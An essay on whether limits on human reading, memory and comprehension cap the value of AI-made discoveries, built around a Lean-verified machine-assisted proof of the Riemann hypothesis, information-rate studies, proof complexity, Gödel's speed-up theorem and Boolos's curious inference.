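# Does human understanding limit the benefit of an advanced AI's discoveries? Communication, verification and the explanation of machine-generated proofs

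## The argument that human understanding limits what an AI's discoveries are worth

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model, Claude, was 17 million lines of computer code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop and use the software that checks such code, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it yet.

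It may become common for an advanced AI to discover more than people can read, follow or learn, and some writers conclude that this limits how much good its discoveries can do. According to this view, the communication argument, if a discovery helps people only as far as somebody can tell it to them and they can grasp it, then human comprehension caps the value of even a vastly more capable machine. Mathematics is the best place to test the argument, because software can determine whether a machine's proof is right before any person has understood it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable.

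### What a proof does

A proof starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches the statement they want to establish through a series of justified steps. It shows that the statement is true, and it may also show why. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives an example, requiring little more than school algebra, in which a proof shows that a statement is true without showing why.

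Some whole numbers are sums of two squares: 5 = 2² + 1², and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares (7² + 4², or 8² + 1²). This always happens, and one way to prove it is to write down an identity:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the equation by multiplying out both sides. On the right, −2abcd and +2abcd cancel, and what remains matches the left. This proves the equation but doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from.

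Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Since −i is also a square root of −1 and obeys the same rules of arithmetic, swapping i for −i throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. So if α* is the number α after the swap, then (αβ)* = α*β*. The norm of α = a + bi is N(α) = αα* = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², so the norms are exactly the sums of two squares. Since N(αβ) = αβα*β* = N(α)N(β), the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. The strange identity comes from taking norms of both sides of the ordinary multiplication (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i.

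The two arguments are equally conclusive, but a reader who follows the one about norms also learns about a number system and a symmetry that are fundamental to number theory today.

Avigad uses cases like this to argue that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities. A teacher who says a student understands complex analysis will, if pressed, list problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply correctly. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to find that proof and others like it. Mathematicians often feel they have checked a proof line by line without understanding it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most of them also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another.

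Philosophers have not settled on this account. An essay in Boston Review presents it alongside the view that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, and reports that no two philosophers working on the question agree. The disagreement matters little here, since a person who has only a computer's verdict has neither the plan nor the abilities. But Avigad's account has a practical advantage, because abilities come in degrees, a research community can have them collectively, and one can test for them by checking what people can do after a proof appears that they could not do before.

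### How certification came apart from understanding

For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to read and follow it, so whoever certified a proof had also, to a fair extent, understood it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that this gave proofs a special standing. A person can believe a proof without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it alone.

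A formal proof changes this because it is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. People write and check such proofs in software called a proof assistant. Alpöge used Lean, whose users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. Hybrid Horizons' essay *The Reader Number* (August 2026) describes the resulting imbalance: rerunning a formal check now takes almost no effort and no knowledge of the mathematics, while understanding the proof still takes a person hours or weeks. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read through the Riemann code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

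Benjamin Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always a residue. William Thurston held a similar view about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof used a massive computation and caused controversy. In a passage that Avigad quotes, Thurston attributed the controversy to a desire for human understanding of the proof, and hardly at all to doubt that the theorem was true.

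Collas's line goes too far if it means that a certified but opaque proof is worth nothing. Mathematicians have proved a large body of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even if nobody understands Alpöge's proof. But mathematicians had also hoped for new ideas to use elsewhere, and certification doesn't provide them. The Hindustan Times quotes James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, as saying of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true".

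### The argument in four steps

The communication argument, set out as premises and a conclusion, runs like this:

1. A discovery benefits people only if it reaches them.
2. It reaches them through language and study.
3. People can take in and grasp only a limited amount.
4. So, beyond some point, more machine intelligence adds little human benefit.

The communication argument is compatible with the machine making the discoveries. This separates it from two related arguments about the limits of intelligence itself. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so no amount of intelligence yields reliable long-range predictions. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. The blog Noahpinion discusses a related idea from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that in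 many real-world tasks the error is mostly unavoidable and trained humans already perform close to the limit. Either claim could be right even if the communication argument is wrong, and vice versa.

The fear behind the argument predates current AI. In 1993 the mathematician Ronald Graham told *Scientific American* how discouraging it would be to ask a computer about the Riemann hypothesis and hear that it is true, "but you won't be able to understand the proof" (quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations Ronald Graham*). He did not say that the answer would be useless.

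*Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature* by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000), gives a fuller, fictional version of the argument. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, now do the leading research. They share findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot use, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Human scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman work, by deciphering old papers and taking devices apart to learn the physics behind them.

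So ordinary people can understand the new science only through language and study, and they do not get very far. Yet Chiang's editorialist, who lives in an economy of abundance, writes that "No one denies the many benefits of metahuman science". Human scientists even study a metahuman particle collider with a portable neutrino detector, itself a metahuman device whose workings they cannot explain. They have, however, lost their part in original research. The story is not evidence about what AI will do, but it shows that a person can accept all of the argument's claims about human limits and still reject its conclusion.

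The closest recent statement of the argument is *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay by the computational biologist Matthew Carter. Carter expects AI systems to express findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, especially once they form their own research communities and write for each other. Carter argues that a finding is useful only if it becomes a therapy, a material or a policy, which means passing through laboratories, clinics and regulators run by people. "Discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", Carter writes, and the main risk is that they remain unused in a mass of output that no institution can understand. As a remedy, Carter proposes a "translation layer" of systems that explain what other systems have found.

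Carter also raises the awkward case of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter answers that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI-made science may have no such history. This answer seems incomplete. The trials supplied evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and doctors could run the same trials on a compound that a machine proposed for reasons they cannot follow. They would still need to know what to make, whom to give it to and what to measure. That is much less than understanding the discovery, but Carter is right that somebody has to be able to extract that information.

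### Two kinds of benefit

The metformin and neutrino detector examples show that the word "reaches" is ambiguous. Some benefits arise only when a person understands a discovery, as when a researcher learns a new idea and applies it to another problem. These are benefits through understanding. Benefits through use come from a product, a procedure or an established fact that people can use without understanding why it works. The Riemann proof offers both, since the deleted "if" is a benefit through use and the hoped-for ideas would be a benefit through understanding.

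The argument depends on an ambiguity in "reaches". If a discovery can reach people with or without their understanding it, then it must reach them to help them, but language and study are not the only route, since a pill is another. If "reaches" means "becomes understood by", then study is the route, but a discovery can help people without reaching them. The argument is therefore sound at most for benefits that come through understanding. Those still include most of what mathematicians say they want, and perhaps most of what lets people go on steering research themselves.

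Even with that restriction, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises limit how much people can learn, not how much that learning is worth. Suppose a mathematician has H hours for study over a career, and that a given discovery takes h hours to learn and is then worth v. The total value of what this person learns can be at most H × r, where r is the highest ratio v/h among the available discoveries. Human limits fix H but not r, which a more capable machine could raise by finding things more worth knowing or by explaining them so well that h falls. If better explanations halved the learning time for everything, the mathematician could learn twice as much in the same career. The conclusion requires r to stop rising at some point, and the premises give no reason why it should.

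### Three limits on what people can take in

Whether r stops rising depends on which human limit applies. People often confuse three such limits: how fast words pass from a source to a person, how much the person must already know, and whether some things are too complex for any learner to master.

The speed of words is the easiest to picture. At one line a second, eight hours a day, reading Alpöge's 17 million lines would take about 590 days. But within a week, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same pace. These are times for reading the lines, not for understanding them, since even the short version is code for a computer to check. But the difference between them shows that the length of one message is a poor measure of how much there is to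 say. A better measure is description length, the length of the shortest message that conveys something to a listener, given what the listener already knows.

The last clause of that definition concerns prior knowledge, on which there are data, though from long before machines made discoveries. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing little and absorb information at a limited rate. Isaac Newton wrote of seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replies that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or learning a narrower field and working in teams.

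Jones looked for both responses in United States patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age figures are the weakest evidence, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors in the search, and those inventors were not a random sample.

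In fields where patents build on more earlier patents, teams are larger and inventors are more specialised, but surprisingly, inventors do not start any later. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose careers partly by expected income. Nobody will study for many extra years to enter a field that pays no better, so people spend similar amounts of time in education across fields and specialise more narrowly where there is more to learn.

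Jones gives the communication argument some support but also shows a way around it. The burden is real, and in the model it slows economic growth because each inventor can do less alone. But the limit on what people can grasp applies to each person separately, and a team can know more than any of its members. In Jones's example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and Federico Faggin did. Jones also remarks that physical goods pass easily from one owner to another while knowledge in a person's head does not, which is close to the distinction between using a discovery and understanding it. In the study, the people who extend technology have to learn more and more, but a buyer can use the finished chip without learning any of it.

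If a proof is too complex for any learner to master, however, more time, schooling or people would not obviously help. Avigad notes that people can keep only so much in mind at once, and can carry out only so many steps before they lose track of where they are. Mathematicians get around this by dividing a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that a reader can understand one at a time. Avigad compares this to assembling a large machine on a small table by working on one piece at a time. The method works only if the proof can be divided into pieces small enough to understand. If some important truth has only proofs that cannot be divided this way, Graham's computer would be right, and permanently so. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof is such a case, since "nobody understands it" described only its first days.

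### What would decide the matter

The main replies to the communication argument each turn on a question of fact.

- How much of the benefit of a discovery can arrive through use, with nobody understanding why it works?
- Will a machine that discovers well also explain well, as the experience of Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, suggests, since Baker, a mathematician, already uses AI to understand ideas better?
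- How far can explanation shorten a discovery before it reaches a core that nobody can simplify any more?

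## How fast people can take in information

The communication argument assumes that people can take in and understand only a limited amount of information. For most of a century, researchers have measured how fast people take in information, usually in bits per second.

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives the example of a listener who has narrowed the next syllable down to two candidates. Hearing the syllable then supplies one bit, and if there were four candidates it would supply two. Each doubling adds a bit, so picking out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes ten. *Interactive Inference* (2025) sets out a more general definition by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A message that the listener expected with probability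 P carries −log₂ P bits, so a message with a probability of 1/8 carries three bits, and one that the listener was certain of carries none.

### Speech, behaviour and reading

The broadest measurement of speech comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages, using 15 short texts that meant much the same in each language. They counted syllables per second, leaving out the longer pauses, and used large collections of written text to estimate how unpredictable a syllable is to someone who knows the one before it in the same word. Multiplying the two figures gives bits per second. A Vietnamese syllable carries 8.0 bits and a Basque one 4.8, but people talk faster in languages whose syllables carry less. The average rate was about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

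Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate a lower rate, about 10 bits a second, for human behaviour in general. The estimate depends on how many different actions would affect a task and how quickly a person chooses among them. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

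Zheng and Meister also looked at contests in which people take in information before acting on it, to test whether slow fingers might explain the low rates. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Another contestant memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising random binary digits is equivalent to 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister treat many of these numbers as estimates that are probably right to within a factor of two.

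Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that the result leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include reading a proof. Jiang (2026) raises a more relevant doubt in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. All the estimates come from outward behaviour, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. For example, a mathematician who suddenly sees how a proof works may have done a great deal of thinking that can't be measured from their typing.

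Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and fiction at 260. At five characters a word and one bit a character, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits a second. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, which puts the ceiling at about 800 even with an optimised print size. Zheng and Meister say that speed readers who reach 700 words a minute lose comprehension.

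*A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute. That is close to the speed at which they read. If listening and reading reach their limits at about the same speed, the limit is more likely to lie in how people process language than in their eyes. A faster screen or a better voice would then help very little.

### How much a person can hold in mind

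Following an argument also requires keeping several of its parts in mind at once, but working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later estimated about four for tasks in which people get little help from long-term memory or from grouping the items. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reconciles the two numbers by attributing the difference to long-term memory. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate about how to define and measure the underlying limit.

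What counts as one item depends on what a person has learned. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people tried to recall lists of words while prevented from silently rehearsing them. Participants recalled about three chunks, or units of memory, whether the lists contained single words or pairs they had learned thoroughly beforehand. Three pairs are six words, so prior learning doubled the number of words they could recall, while their capacity in chunks stayed the same.

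Chunks can also contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of paragraphs built from phrases, phrases from words, and words from letters. A limit of three or four items is therefore severe for a beginner but much less so for an expert, who may hold a whole theory as a single chunk.

### Why the cost of a message depends on the listener

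Coupé and colleagues put the information rate of speech at 39 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister calculate that a comfortable spoken presentation, at 160 words a minute, delivers only 13. Part of the gap arises because Coupé and colleagues cut out the pauses. Much of the rest comes from how much each calculation assumes the listener already knows. Coupé and colleagues allow for one piece of context, the previous syllable of the same word. Zheng and Meister use an estimate of one bit a character, which allows for far more of the patterns in English, and a listener who can guess most of what is coming learns less from hearing it.

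The description length of a message is the number of bits needed to convey it to a particular listener, so it depends on what that listener already knows. If K is everything the listener knows and P(x | K) is the probability of message x given that knowledge, the best possible code for x needs about −log₂ P(x | K) bits. For example, if a lecturer wants to tell an audience which of 1,024 methods solved a problem, a newcomer who thinks them all equally likely needs ten bits, while a specialist who has narrowed them down to eight equally likely methods needs three.

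The sums of two squares from the previous section show how much a single concept can shorten a statement. The identity for multiplying two such sums has the four terms ac, bd, ad and bc on its right-hand side. Multiplying ten sums of two squares also gives a sum of two squares, but the identity then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms, each a product of ten letters. A reader who knows about norms of Gaussian integers needs only the statement that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. For twenty sums, the identity has more than a million terms, while the statement about norms stays the same.

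A reader who doesn't know the Gaussian integers must first learn the definition, which takes a few lines and some practice. They only have to learn it once, and every later message that uses the concept can then be shorter. New knowledge therefore adds to what the next generation has to learn, as Jones emphasises in work on inventors, but it can also make other things easier to learn. Which effect is larger will vary from field to field.

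A short message isn't always helpful, however. "The alphabetically first of the shortest proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts" picks out exactly one proof in under twenty words, but nobody could work out the proof from this description because the search would take far too long. A message conveys a proof to a person only if they can work out the proof from it in a reasonable time, so a good explanation is often longer than the shortest possible description.

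### Reading the Riemann proof line by line

The proof that Alpöge released is 17,374,215 lines long and spread over 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The previous section allowed one second a line, but the measurements above give some reason to allow ten. If Lean code were as predictable as English, a line of 100 characters would carry about 100 bits, which would take ten seconds to read at Zheng and Meister's rate.

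At that pace, the whole proof takes about 48,260 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The compact version, at about 76,000 lines, takes about 211 hours, or a little over five weeks of full-time work. Alpöge's colleagues also made an edition of about 300,000 lines that, according to Techno-Science, puts the readability of the reasoning first.

| Version | Lines | 10 seconds a line | 1 minute a line | 10 minutes a line |
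| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17,374,215 | 24 years | 145 years | 1,448 years |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 833 hours | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 211 hours | 1,267 hours | 6.3 years |

(Years are working years of 2,000 hours.)

The result depends mostly on the time per line, which is a guess. Nobody has measured how long mathematicians need for a line of Lean, and it surely varies a lot, since some lines are routine and one crucial line might take a week. The ratio between the original and the compact version, about 229 to 1, doesn't depend on that guess if the lines are equally hard, but they may not be, because compact code tends to pack more into each line. The table also makes the readable edition look like four times as much work as the compact one, even though its makers wrote it to be easier. The count of 76,000 excludes comments and blank lines.

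The calculation also assumes that the reader already knows Lean and the relevant parts of Mathlib. As Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, Alpöge's code builds directly on Mathlib, so it can refer to thousands of definitions and theorems by name without repeating them. Its length is in effect a description length for a reader who has Mathlib at hand. The table doesn't include the time a mathematician without that background would need to look up those names.

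Even so, the size of the original file greatly overstates what a reader would need to take in. Nearly three quarters of what the letters in ordinary English text could carry is already redundant. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1.3 bits per letter, against 4.7 if all 26 letters were equally likely and came in random order. Alpöge's code is padded more crudely. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expected much of the material to prove unnecessary. He was right, since the compact version proves the same theorems in less than half a percent of the lines.

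Even 76,000 lines is only an upper limit on how much text the proof needs. It is the length of the shortest version anyone had made within a week, and a shorter one may be possible.

### From one reader to many

This section has so far considered a single reader, but the communication argument is about people in general. Zheng and Meister stress that a person can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. But a thousand mathematicians can consider a thousand possibilities at once, and the measurements put no limit on how many people can work on a problem.

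Suppose 100 people divide up the original 17.4 million lines. At ten seconds a line, each person finishes their part in about 483 hours, or 12 weeks. Each then gives the others a one-hour talk on what their part establishes, which brings the total to about 583 hours per person. By then, each person knows one part in detail and has heard an hour about each of the other 99.

Whether that is good enough depends on how the parts fit together. If each part ends in a lemma that the others can use as it stands, an hour is plenty, because a colleague needs only the statement of the lemma and can leave the proof to the person who read it. Specialists already rely on each other in this way, which is a benefit through use within research itself. Relying on a lemma is also fairly safe when a computer has checked it, since the colleague doesn't have to trust anyone's competence. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer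 und KI* reports that mathematicians in one field often struggle to understand even the abstracts of papers in another, and that formal checking could allow larger collaborations between them.

Writing extends the division of labour over time, since a reader today can use a theorem whose author died a century ago. But a library doesn't make anyone read faster, and anyone who wants to understand the theorem must still study it. Better descriptions are the most useful thing to accumulate, such as a textbook chapter that replaces a dozen papers or a concept that replaces a thousand lines of proof.

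A serious objection to this is that one person may have to understand the whole of an idea before anybody can reuse it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had this trouble with one of his own proofs, which he asked Lean's users to check and, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) puts it, to clarify. Scholze told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had doubted whether he had "the mental capacity to rebuild this in my head again". He said that the proof had "many moving parts", and that when one of its parameters shifted it was hard to know which parts would move and by how much. A group can divide the work of checking such a proof, because every step is either valid or not. Adapting the proof to a new problem is harder to divide, because someone has to change one part and foresee what that does to the rest. If a different person knows each part, every change means asking all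 of them.

Noticing that an idea would be useful elsewhere is even harder to divide among people. Someone has to know enough about both the idea and the other problem to see the match. If nobody does, it may go unnoticed no matter how many people have read the proof.

The objection seems right about reuse, but grasping an idea "whole" need not mean grasping it line by line. The experiments on chunks suggest that a person can work with a large structure once they have learned to treat its pieces as units, and many people use norms without having every proof about them in mind. So someone has to reduce an idea to a few units that one person can handle together, and leave the details to colleagues, books or software. No one had done that for the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it. According to HeadTopics, he acknowledged that it used methods from outside his specialty that he did not fully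 understand.

The limit on how much information one person can take in is quite low. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than four gigabytes. More realistically, someone who spent a career of 80,000 working hours entirely on reading, at Brysbaert's average speed, would get through about 1.1 billion words, or some 11,000 long books. An AI system could easily produce more than that, so people will have to choose what to read.

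But the Riemann proof is far below this limit, since a person could take in the compact version in about five weeks. If a specialist studies it for a year and still can't say why the theorem is true, slow reading won't be the reason. The premise also says that people can *grasp* only a limited amount, and the measurements provide much less evidence about that. The people in these studies typed, memorised cards, recalled lists of words and read ordinary prose, but none of them had to understand a new mathematical idea.

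## Whether some truths are too complex for any human to follow

People can make up for slow reading and a small working memory by taking more time and writing things down. Philosophers disagree about whether some truths would still be too complex for anyone to follow, however long they studied, and logicians have proved several theorems that bear on the question.

### Closed minds and universal explainers

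The best-known argument that some truths are beyond human understanding comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so McGinn sees no reason why people should be able to grasp everything. A truth we can't understand would be no stranger in itself than any other, and a different kind of mind might find it easy.

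McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks that some property of the brain explains it, but that people can't form a concept of that property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not their brains. Observing the brain shows them only tissue, and theories that explain the tissue need only more physical concepts.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his argument is that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If the brain is such a computer, other minds can outdo it only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with pencils, paper and machines. Deutsch thinks that saying a truth would still be out of reach amounts to saying that the world is inexplicable, which he compares to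 an appeal to the supernatural.

The communication argument is weakest in its step from computing to understanding. Lean's kernel is the small part of the program that accepts or rejects each logical step. With enough paper and time, a clerk could do the kernel's work on the Riemann proof by hand. The clerk would then know that the proof is valid but have no idea why the theorem is true. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Some critics replied that the person, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they do, this doesn't support the communication argument, which is about what people gain, because the clerk still learns only that the proof is valid.

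Deutsch could answer that people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising them until they have one that works, not by imitating a machine. This is a much better description of learning, but the theory of computation doesn't imply that this kind of learning can reach everything. Even if a brain could in principle run the program of a mind that understands some theory, study might never bring a human brain to that state.

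McGinn's comparison with animals also has a gap. Monkeys can't even state the theories they fail to grasp, whereas people can keep defining new concepts from old ones. Nobody can picture a square root of −1, yet students learn to calculate with it. But such successes can't settle the dispute, because a concept that people can't master would never be among the ones they have mastered.

The dispute is narrower for machine proofs. People chose Lean's rules and basic terms, and every other term in a Lean proof is ultimately defined using them, so a person can check any single step. There may still be too many steps to follow, or the proof may depend on objects that nobody learns to treat as units. But these are mostly questions of quantity, and logicians know a fair amount about the lengths of proofs.

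### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel published a note about formal systems of arithmetic, each with a precise language, axioms and rules of proof. In a first-order system, a statement can refer to "every number" but not to "every set of numbers". A second-order system allows both, a third-order system adds sets of sets, and so on. Each system proves everything the systems below it prove, as well as some statements they can't.

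Gödel's result is about theorems that two neighbouring systems both prove. For any function f that a computer could in principle calculate, however fast it grows, infinitely many of these theorems have a shortest proof in the lower system that is longer than f(k), where k is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the higher system. For example, if f(k) is 2ᵏ and the shortest proof of one of these theorems in the higher system has 100 lines, its shortest proof in the lower system has more than 2¹⁰⁰ lines.

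Gödel measured length in lines and gave no proof. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published the following short argument in 1971 for length measured in symbols. Let S be the stronger system, W the weaker one, and G a sentence that S proves and W doesn't. Suppose that some computable function f limits how much longer W's proofs can be than S's.

1. For any sentence A, S has a short proof of "G or A": prove G, then add "or A". The length is a fixed number plus roughly the length of A.
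2. If W also proves "G or A", then by our supposition it has a proof no longer than a limit that a computer can calculate.
3. A computer could therefore go through all of W's proofs up to that limit and determine whether W proves "G or A".
4. W proves "G or A" exactly when A follows from W's axioms together with "not G". So the computer could determine everything that follows from those axioms. But no program can do this for a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and W with "not G" is consistent because W doesn't prove G.

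So no such f exists.

### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos found a concrete case in which the difference in length is easy to see. The argument in Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, has five premises. They involve an object 1, an operation s, which we can read as "add one", a function F and a property D:

- F(n, 1) = s1, for every n.
- F(1, sx) = ssF(1, x), for every x.
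- F(sn, sx) = F(n, F(sn, x)), for every n and x.
- 1 has the property D.
- If x has the property D, so does sx.

The conclusion is that F(5, 5) has the property D, where 5 is short for ssss1. This is plainly true, because D holds for 1 and, if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next one. But F grows very fast.

| n | F(n, x) | F(n, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2x | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to the power x | 16 |
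| 3 | a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below | 65,536 |
| 4 | the same stacking, repeated | a stack of 65,536 twos |

The obvious first-order proof goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to F(5, 5), which is far larger than anything in the table. Cleverer first-order proofs are shorter, but still too long for anyone ever to write down. Ketland, a philosopher who put the example into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, gives their minimum size as a stack of 65,536 twos. A stack of only five twos has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

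The second-order proof fits on a page but needs a new concept. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.

1. If x is in N, so is F(1, x). This holds for x = 1, because F(1, 1) is s1. Each time x goes up by one, F(1, x) goes up by two, which keeps it in N. So the values of x for which F(1, x) is in N form an inductive set, and that set includes all of N.
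2. Call n good if F(n, x) is in N whenever x is. We have just shown that 1 is good. If n is good, then sn is good too. F(sn, 1) is s1, which is in N, and if F(sn, x) is in N, then F(sn, sx) is F applied to n and a member of N, so it's in N as well.
3. The good numbers therefore form an inductive set, which includes all of N. Since 5 is in N, 5 is good, so F(5, 5) is in N.
4. By the last two premises, the things with property D form an inductive set. F(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set, so it has property D.

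The proof never calculates F(5, 5). In *Boolos Curious Inference*, Isabelle/HOL quickly verifies a version of it in fourteen lemmas.

Neither the premises nor the conclusion of Boolos' curious inference mentions sets, and a person who looked for a proof using only the terms of the question would never finish. Benzmüller and Kerber conclude from this in *A Lost Proof* that a proof can become unmanageably long if we restrict it to the order of logic used to state the problem. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) had software find the proof, but only after they had done the hard part by supplying one or two suitable definitions.

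Boolos also concluded that people's reasoning here can't be much like a standard first-order proof, because they quickly see that the inference is valid. Anyone who judged the inference by its shortest first-order proof would wrongly think that no human could follow it.

### What the theorem leaves open

New concepts can't shorten every proof. Lean's users can already define sets, sets of sets and so on, so they already benefit from Boolos's move. To shorten proofs further in the way Gödel described, they would need new axioms and reasons to believe them. In the argument about W and S, for example, G could be the statement that W is consistent. The shorter proofs would then depend on accepting something that W can't prove.

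Some short theorems have only enormous proofs in any formal system, however strong. If a program could calculate a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof, it could determine whether the statement is provable by searching every proof up to that limit. No program can do that for all statements. So whatever system people adopt, some theorems will have proofs that are too long to write out in practice.

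But people may not care about any of those theorems. A sentence like "G or A" is artificial, and Boolos designed his example to be extreme. Harvey Friedman found more natural theorems, about finite trees, that have ordinary proofs in strong systems and extremely long ones in weaker systems. He was looking for examples of this kind, though, so they don't show how common such statements are among the questions mathematicians ask for other reasons.

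Some truths are certainly incompressible. A series of n coin tosses has 2ⁿ possible results, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the full record, so fewer than one result in a thousand has such a description. The record of a million tosses almost certainly takes about a million bits to convey, whatever concepts the listener has. But the record contains nothing to understand, and anyone who needs the 40,000th toss can look it up.

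Other truths have no proof from the usual axioms. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the longest time a very simple computer with n internal states can run before it stops. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) reports Elliot Glazer's result that the value of BB(230) is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. BB(230) is a definite whole number, but its value can't be proved from those axioms. Ten years earlier, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia had shown the same for BB(8000). This limit applies to a machine that reasons from ZFC as much as to a person, so it doesn't create a gap between them.

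The same goes for proofs of astronomical length, since no AI could write them out either. Proofs would support the communication argument only if they were too long for people to follow but short enough for a machine to produce.

### Whether every logical truth has a short proof

Boolos avoided a proof too long to write out by changing the proof system. A limit that no change of system could remove would be more serious, and whether one exists is a famous open problem.

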